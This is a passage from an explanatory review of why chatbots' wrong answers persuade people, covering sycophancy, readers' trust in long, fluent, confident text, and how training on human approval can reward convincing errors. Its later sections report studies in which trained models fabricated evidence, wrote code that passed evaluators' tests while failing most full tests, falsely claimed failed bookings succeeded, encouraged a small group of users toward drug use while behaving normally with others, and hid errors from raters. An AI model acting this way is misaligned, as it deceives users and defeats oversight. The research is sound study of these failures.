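If chatbots often give way when challenged, a refusal to do so can also be evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a user thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong and says "The answer should be C". In Kim and Khashabi's data, models resisted this challenge in 24.3% of cases when they were right and 7.1% when they were wrong, so a model that resists is right about 77% of the time. The user can then reasonably be somewhat more confident in the answer. But the calculation assumes that the user names the right answer whenever the model is wrong, and a user who merely has doubts can't do that.

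### What a decisive test would record

A study could test the two views against each other by comparing right with wrong first answers, and doubts with neutral follow-ups, which the BCG study did not do. It would also randomly vary the type of challenge, using a bare "are you sure?", a request for reasons, a piece of contrary evidence or a flat counterclaim. If questioning makes chatbots argue harder, they should add more new arguments for wrong answers after a doubt than after a neutral follow-up. If they usually give way, they should mostly drop their wrong answers when challenged.

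The scoring would need more than two outcomes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) separates replies that commit to a wrong answer from replies that withdraw an answer without giving another, and reports that combining them can reverse a comparison. A model that starts out wrong can also move to a different wrong answer, which is neither a defence nor a correction. Simple word-matching is not accurate enough for grading. Aamir and Bin Adil found that it underestimated surrender by 18 to 24 percentage points, presumably because a reply can mention the right answer while rejecting it. Researchers should also record whether any checking described in each reply took place, and how confident a reader is after reading it.

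It would be best to test how chatbots respond to challenges using objections from real users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined cases in which the assistant had challenged a user's view. Real users pushed back in 19.3% of cases when a judge model rated the assistant correct and 23.8% when it rated the assistant incorrect. For a language model playing the user, the figures were 21.1% and 48.8%. The gap for real users was wider, 14% against 27%, when a different model did the rating, but simulated users' objections were still a better sign of error. A test that relied on simulated users would therefore make giving way look wiser than it is.

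## The view that readers take length and fluency for accuracy

Many users believe a chatbot's answer without ever questioning it, so neither persuasion bombing nor sycophancy can start. A different account attributes the persuasion mostly to readers, who judge an answer partly by how long, smooth and confident it is. A chatbot can write a long, smooth, confident explanation for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, so a wrong answer could convince people even if the model had no tendency to defend it.

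### What psychologists found before chatbots

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, had students read three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some students believed the exam would start soon enough to affect them, and others believed it was ten years away. The number of arguments had more effect on students with nothing at stake, while the quality had more effect on those who might have to take the exam. In a companion experiment, students with little at stake agreed more after reading three strong and three weak arguments than after reading three strong ones alone, seemingly just because there were more arguments. Students with more at stake showed no such gain.

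Replications of this line of research have had mixed results. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a related finding from 1983, that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) revised the procedure and found the effect. Other researchers repeated the revised version in nine places with 1,219 people and found a much smaller effect. None of these tests varied the number of arguments, so they support the general theory more than the finding about quantity.

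Another cue is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the legible statements true more often. The best-replicated effect of this kind comes from repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) found that repeated statements still seemed somewhat truer a month later. The effect of legibility is less well established. Vogel and colleagues (2020) found that visual clarity matters more for judgements of beauty, and ease of understanding more for judgements of truth. The weakness of the legibility effect therefore gives chatbot users little protection, because chatbot prose is usually very easy to understand.

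People also take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to compare two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that fitted the results well, while the other gave more extreme ones and was overconfident. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and think them more knowledgeable. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) partly confirmed this in 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who expressed uncertainty as a probability or a range. A chatbot could therefore probably express doubt in numbers without losing its users' trust.

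### How far a long explanation should move a reader

Whether these cues mislead anyone depends on how often they accompany right and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right ($R$) rather than wrong ($W$), once the reader has seen that its explanation is long ($L$), are

$$\frac{P(R\mid L)}{P(W\mid L)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(L\mid R)}{P(L\mid W)}$$

Suppose a reader thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the chatbot writes long explanations equally often for right and wrong answers, the ratio of those two rates is 1, and a long explanation should leave the reader's estimate at 70%. A reader who assumes that long explanations are twice as likely when the answer is right will double the odds to 14 to 3, or about 82%. If wrong answers in fact came with long explanations more often, the reader's estimate should fall below 70%,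 and raising it to 82% would be a larger error.

The same reader will also trust short answers too little. Suppose they think that 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones come with long explanations. If they start out 70% confident that an answer is right, seeing that it is short lowers their confidence to 57%, again for no good reason.

The mistake can compound over a conversation. If the reader asks a follow-up question, gets another long reply and counts it as fresh evidence of the same strength, their belief rises from 82% to 90%. A third long reply raises it to 95%, even if the chatbot's arguments get no stronger. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so length alone would not make wrong answers more persuasive than right ones.

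### Longer explanations and what readers learned from them

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues tested whether real readers behave this way. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from high-school physics to world history, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The 301 participants in the main experiments each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

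The researchers also measured how confident the models were, but did not show participants these numbers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave its chosen letter, compared with the other three. For trivia, they showed GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

To compare people with models, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by how confident someone was in them, and calculated how far confidence was from accuracy in each group:

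$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$th group and $N$ is the total number of answers. If readers are 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% are right, the group's error is 0.3, which is then weighted by the group's size. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' error and the model's. Another score measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

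| Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers of default explanations | Readers when the wording matched the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Telling right from wrong, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Telling right from wrong, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
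| Telling right from wrong, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. GPT-4o's calibration gap looks small, but the measure ignores the direction of errors. GPT-4o was slightly underconfident on the trivia questions, while its readers were more often overconfident.

Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted both easy and hard questions, so they included more on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does not as easily explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

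In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reason, just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Readers were more confident after short explanations than after these bare statements, and more confident still after long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Much as in the Bayesian example, the extra text raised readers' belief without helping them sort the answers.

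The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Bona et al. (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, included a placebo text in their tests and concluded that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text contained. But their judges were language models, so the result is weak evidence about people.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"), and readers' confidence followed the wording closely. This suggested making the model sound unsure when its own probability was low. Under such a rule, shown in the right-hand column of the table, both measures improved for all three models. But the researchers simulated the rule instead of testing it on new readers. They kept the existing ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence and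 discarded the rest. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. When they tried every other cut-off for GPT-3.5, readers still did better on average than with default explanations.

Better calibration did not produce better answers. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

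### Why fewer people ask a follow-up question

In the 308-person experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an explanation made people much less likely to ask a follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong. After each answer, participants could write a question or choose an option saying they were satisfied. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, they wrote a question 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. The drop for right answers was similar, from 71.4% to 28.2%.

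Participants never saw a reply to their questions, so the experiment can't show what they would have learned by asking. It does suggest that people who question a chatbot, like the 72 BCG consultants, are unusual, because most readers stop once they have an explanation. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. Participants rated how well each explanation justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and the averages were nearly identical, at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

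Links to sources had a more useful effect. When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, to 68.2%. With sources, people also asked more questions about wrong answers (47.1%) than right ones (34.4%), which they had not done with explanations. Much of the benefit disappeared when answers had both sources and an explanation, with agreement with wrong answers at 76.9%.

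Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the system was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they were wrong more often than not. Some participants wrote that simply having sources made an answer more credible, which is the same kind of shortcut as trusting an explanation because it is long.

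Some explanations contradicted themselves. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants still agreed with wrong answers like this 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent, so some readers evidently noticed the contradictions. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained one, and the researchers did not include them deliberately, so some of the difference could come from the particular questions.

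### The evaluators of innovation entries

Factual questions are a narrow test, since companies also use AI for decisions that need judgement. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

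Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an entry. Both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone, but adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions further. In a later version of the paper, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because the rationales led people to reject more entries that an expert panel wanted to advance. The researchers attribute this to people "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

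Lane and colleagues found that people followed the AI more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. That fits the view that readers treat a coherent story as a sign of accuracy. But this could also happen because it is easy to write a persuasive rejection of an entry with an obvious flaw, and people would probably have rejected that entry anyway.

It is also unclear how much the rationales added to overall agreement. Okoone, a consultancy, reports agreement of about 75% in both AI groups, compared with 54% among people who never saw the recommendations. If those figures are right, most of the deference came from seeing a recommendation, with or without a rationale, and the rationales mainly changed which recommendations people followed. "Wrong" is also less definite here than in a trivia quiz, because the standard was the judgement of other experts, and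 an evaluator who disagreed with them about a health start-up may have been right.

### Where persuasive wording made little difference

If confident, polished language makes readers trust an answer, more of it should produce more trust. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The three kinds of explanation were similar in average length, so the study mainly tested style.

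People followed GPT-4o significantly more often when it gave neutral explanations than when it gave none, but extremely persuasive explanations did not clearly produce the expected increase. The researchers suggest that people may have found them unconvincing. None of the groups differed reliably in accuracy or in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

Explanations in general still showed signs of causing harm. In an exploratory analysis, people given explanations followed wrong predictions more often than people without them, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. About 30% of people given GPT-4o's bare prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those given persuasive explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

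These participants had advantages that most chatbot users lack. They could compare the explanation with the table, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right. People who have just seen a glowing argument turn out to be wrong have good reason to discount the next one. Participants in the 308-person experiment got no such feedback.

Evidence from another set of experiments turned out to be weaker than it first looked. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Ruth Cohen and others in which people caught 16.2% of a system's errors when they read a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw the model's estimated probability of being right. The first version of Cohen's paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox", but in August 2026 the researchers dropped that title and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they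 tested were not statistically significant (p = .055). This doesn't rule out an effect, but the result is too uncertain to support a general claim about explanations. SmarterArticles concludes that explanations help or hurt depending on whether readers can check them, which would also account for the weak effects in the study by Marusich and colleagues.

### When the cues stop tracking knowledge

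One might object that readers are being sensible, since a long and fluent explanation from a person is often a sign of knowledge. Someone who has never studied physics would probably get stuck or say something odd if they tried to write 115 words on why two colliding carts end up with the same velocity. A patient who trusts the doctor with the fuller explanation is using a reasonable rule.

The rule works because people who don't know a subject find it harder to explain. A language model can write fluently about almost anything, and the length depends largely on its instructions. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations by changing the prompt, while the answer stayed the same. Their carts example also shows that a model's reasons need not depend much on the information it has learned. GPT-3.5 had correctly explained that the carts have the same velocity. When prompted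 to be unsure and brief, it wrote that the carts "may have different velocities" and switched to a wrong answer.

Steyvers and colleagues cite research on peer review in which readers found longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length added no information. These readers were academics, who are used to judging arguments, so expertise doesn't seem to remove the bias. But a human reviewer who pads every report will eventually get a reputation for it.

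Confidence works in a similar way. In an experiment by Tenney and colleagues (2007), people playing jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. When both turned out to be wrong about a minor detail, the confident witness became the less credible of the two. So people penalise misplaced confidence if they find out about the mistake. A lawyer who relies on a case invented by a chatbot will find out in court, but someone who asks a chatbot a casual question about history will probably never learn that the answer was wrong.

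One experiment with data analysts nearly removed the link between how well an AI argues and what it knows. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At several points there were two defensible ways to proceed, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

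Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and some specialists may have gone along with it without being persuaded. But a coin toss decided which option the agent argued for, and it would have made an equally honest case for the other. Its ability to argue well for one option was therefore no evidence that the option was better, though the arguments themselves might still have been worth considering.

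Other features of an answer can still help readers judge its accuracy. In the 308-person experiment, only wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves, so checking whether the numbers add up gives a reader better evidence than noticing how many there are. People can also learn to distrust a misleading cue. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements where the easy-to-read ones were more often false, and they began to judge such statements false more often. They learned this because the experimenter told them after each judgement whether they had been right. Programmers who run a chatbot's code get similar feedback within seconds, while people who ask it for legal or medical advice may wait months.

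## The view that training on human approval rewards convincing errors

If readers take length and fluency for accuracy, the people paid to rate chatbot answers probably do too. Companies train chatbots on those ratings, so a bias that would otherwise mislead one reader at a time could affect every answer a chatbot gives. On this view, wrong answers are persuasive because training kept the errors that raters failed to notice, which can happen even if nobody wanted a persuasive chatbot.

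### How a rating becomes a reward

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model so that the score $r$ it gives each answer predicts which of two answers raters will choose. In the usual version, called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula does not measure whether an answer is true, so anything that leads raters to choose an answer raises its score, whether that is accuracy or a confident tone.

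Next, developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the chatbot might end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

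Here $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this training and $\pi$ the chatbot after it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. In the ideal case, the solution is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Under this formula, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows which answers should become more common.

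Suppose, for example, that raters catch 60% of plainly written errors but only 40% of errors that come with an elaborate explanation, and never mistake a right answer for a wrong one. If they find an error in just one of two answers, they choose the other. Otherwise they choose at random. When comparing a plain error with an elaborated one, they catch only the plain error 36% of the time and catch both or neither 48% of the time, so they choose the elaborated error 60% of the time (36% plus half of 48%). They choose a right answer over a plain error 80% of the time, but over an elaborated error only 70% of the time.

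With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 1.33 for right answers, 0.44 for elaborated errors and 0 for plain errors. The table applies the formula to two questions, one the chatbot can't answer and one it gets right 20% of the time before training.

| Type of answer | Before training | Mild training ($\beta=1$) | Strong training ($\beta=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it can't answer: plain error | 50% | 39% | 10% |
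| Question it can't answer: elaborated error | 50% | 61% | 90% |
| Question it sometimes gets right: right answer | 20% | 43% | 97% |
| Question it sometimes gets right: plain error | 40% | 22% | under 1% |
| Question it sometimes gets right: elaborated error | 40% | 35% | 2% |

On the question the chatbot can't answer, training changes only the style of the errors, and the false acceptance rate rises from 50% to 58%. On the other question, strong training makes the chatbot right 97% of the time, but about 90% of its few remaining errors are elaborated, so the rate rises to the same 58%. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise even when training makes the chatbot much more accurate. Training does the most harm on questions where the chatbot can't get more approval by being right.

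### What reward models favour

Much of the early evidence was about the length of answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences. On general questions, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on general questions, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions.

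They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chatbot only for getting close to a target length. On the general questions, its answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. But length alone can't explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers that won only 48% of the time.

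The reward model for the general questions apparently learned little besides a preference for longer answers. It correctly predicted 61.5% of people's choices. After the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers didn't win more often, a new reward model predicted only 52.6%, barely better than chance.

Reward models can also add to the biases in human ratings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list. They then compared models' preferences with the majority view of three people. The models disagreed with the people in 39.4% of cases, and the reward models did so more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. In the data used to train those reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time.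 The reward models seem to have amplified this slight preference.

Training on human approval produces persuasive errors only if the reward model and the eventual readers share a weakness. If a reward model scores jargon too highly, for example, training will produce more jargon, but readers may not find it convincing.

Agreement with the user may be one such weakness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features and checked which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6%.

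In another test, the researchers had the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 score convincing defences of 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space, against corrections. The defence scored higher 95% of the time when the correction was a bare statement such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since the researchers had used a reward model to pick each defence from 4,096 drafts. Still, a chatbot trained on these scores could be rewarded more for arguing well for something false than for stating the truth without reasons.

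Developers have since tried to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and may have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, on school maths problems. It measured how often each model scored a right answer above a wrong one, first when the right answer was concise, at about 170 words, and then when it was padded to nearly 480. The oldest model favoured the padding. Several newer ones penalised it, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. The 2023 findings on length therefore don't describe the best current reward models, at least among those open to outside testing.

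The preference for confidence has lasted better. All five models tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such phrases to right answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average. Training on these scores would teach a chatbot to leave out the warnings that help readers most. That would fit the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that readers receive very little of the information a model's probabilities contain about its errors.

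All five reward models also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers could reduce the biases about length and confidence by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations. The same method didn't work for agreement, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

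Shapira and colleagues had reward models score 128 replies to each of many prompts in which the user held a false belief. Half of the replies endorsed the belief and half corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. This happened slightly more often when the user had just objected to an earlier answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the researchers picked the best-scoring reply from increasingly large samples, agreement became more common on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and less common on the others. This complicates the view that training on approval rewards convincing errors, because the same reward model can make a chatbot more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

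Together, these biases should produce a chatbot that sounds sure of its first answer but gives way when the user objects. That fits the experiments on sycophancy better than it fits GPT-4's persistence with the BCG consultants. Training might still explain the persistence if the consultants mostly asked for reasons without stating their own views, though none of these experiments tested that. In that case, GPT-4 would have had no user opinion to agree with, and the rewards for detail and confidence would have dominated.

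### Whether trained models fooled more people

A biased reward model can encourage convincing errors, but only an experiment with people can show whether those errors convince people. Wen and colleagues ran the main one. In their reading task, Llama 2 answered two-option questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one using a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and the other using a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. Then 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers with the story in front of them.

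For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They based this substitute on a pilot study in which people checked programs by running an average of 2.4 simple tests. Ten students with Python experience judged the finished programs and could write and run their own tests.

| Training | False acceptance rate before | False acceptance rate after | All wrong judgements before | All wrong judgements after |
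|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

According to the paper's summary, false acceptance rose by "24.1%" on reading and "18.3%" on programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 59% and 62%. The share of right answers barely changed.

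Lack of effort doesn't explain the increases. People used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent. In an answer about open-access journals, it invented a passage full of precise economic figures, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In one programming example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full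 set of tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried.

Right answers may also have become less convincing. With the task-specific reward model, overall approval rose by only 6.0 points. About half of the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers should have added about 12 points. People therefore probably accepted fewer of the right answers than before, though the calculation is rough because the false acceptance rate covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

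Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, based on the known right answer or the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors convincing.

The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and people who mostly use simple tests then approved more of them. It is a good demonstration of what weak checks can do, but no human rated anything during that training. The reading task is closer to ordinary RLHF, so its result matters more to this view.

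### The missing stories

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may have caused much of the effect. They had set out to build on the experiment and became suspicious when their copy of the reading model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

The critics found that the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument during training, not the stories. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. The model that had to answer the questions received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. The critics asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it rated 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples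 as insufficient.

For most of its training, the reading model was in the same position as the chatbot with the unanswerable question in the invented example. It could raise its score only by making its arguments sound better, because it couldn't improve its answers by reading more carefully, and the reward model couldn't have detected the improvement if it had.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full stories. The stories were too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

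The critics had changed several things at once, so they did another run with the new model and instructions but with the stories cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full stories were responsible for most of the improvement. But the critics no longer saw what they call reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while accuracy goes down, so either the older model or the original instructions must have contributed to it. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the claim in dispute, since wrong answers can become more convincing while accuracy stays level.

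Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long article. They said a reward model that doesn't see the story therefore imitates realistic supervision. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. The critics object that the paper doesn't mention these choices. They also point out that the judges in the earlier research that supplied the human judgements had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

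The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model, up to a point. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the story for three minutes, which is long enough to look for a quotation, but a reward model that never sees the story is like a rater who never opens the document. The reply is less convincing about the model that answered the questions. Hurried raters might explain why nobody noticed its errors, but not why it had to answer without the story. A company that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about documents would presumably show it the documents.

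The critics did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model still stands. But that model mostly lacked the information it needed to be right, so the finding can't show how often ordinary training has this effect. It is still striking that the model's arguments persuaded people who had the story, because training had tested those arguments only against a reward model that did not have it.

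The critics have shown that similar training can make a model much more accurate when it has the information it needs. They have not ruled out that the remaining errors, 28% of the answers, became more convincing. As the invented example shows, false acceptance can rise even when accuracy rises a great deal. Only another study with people would settle whether that happened here.

The critics also raised few objections to the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. In the latter, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect.

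How much the dispute matters for real chatbots depends on how often their training resembles the unanswerable case. Chatbots do get questions they lack the information to answer. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT about the source of the *Varghese* case, it couldn't consult Westlaw or LexisNexis. If similar questions come up in training, an invented citation may well earn more reward than an admission of ignorance when the raters don't look up the cases, but it should earn less when they do.

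### Paid raters and ordinary users

The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in real products when companies trained on feedback from users. They doubt that the reading experiment shows much about training on ratings from paid annotators.

It makes sense to separate paid raters from users who rate answers, because a company can give paid raters instructions, sources and time, and can check their work. Wen and colleagues, for example, paid their reading evaluators $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and kept only 35 of the 45 people they first hired. A user who clicks a thumbs-up icon gets no training, has no incentive to be accurate, and may have a personal stake in the answer.

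In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues add that users often give feedback before they know the outcome, and can't see everything a chatbot does. In one of their simulations, a chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool returned an error, and users tended to respond badly when told about it. With training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the user might not want to go. Like o3's invented re-checks, the false claim was about work the user couldn't see.

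In another simulation, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged them while behaving normally with everyone else. An evaluator who tested it with typical users would probably have found nothing wrong. Language models played all the users in these simulations, so the results show what such feedback can teach a chatbot but not how often this happens.

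In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how far training for users' immediate satisfaction can make a model's claims differ from the information it has. Their shopping assistant, based on Llama 3, recommended products to customers who could see only the price. The table shows how often it claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it before training | Claimed it after training |
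|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and these estimated beliefs changed less than its claims did. The training seems to have made what the model wrote depend less on what it could tell was true. A language model classified the claims. The figures don't measure whether any customers believed them, but customers in this setup couldn't detect a false claim before buying.

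Delaying feedback could help. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the advice, so a shopper would first learn that the television lacks the feature. In simulations of three kinds of advice and in experiments with people, this method produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high.

Paid raters can be in much the same position as the shopper. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a simple case in which an AI agent runs commands on a computer and the rater sees only a log of the results. If the rater takes a log without error messages as a sign of success, the agent can get a higher rating by hiding the errors. If the rater is too sceptical, the agent can get a higher rating by producing a long, detailed log to prove that it succeeded, even when the rater would have preferred a short one. The paper calls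 this overjustification. Over-long answers could therefore result from raters' distrust as well as from their being easily impressed.

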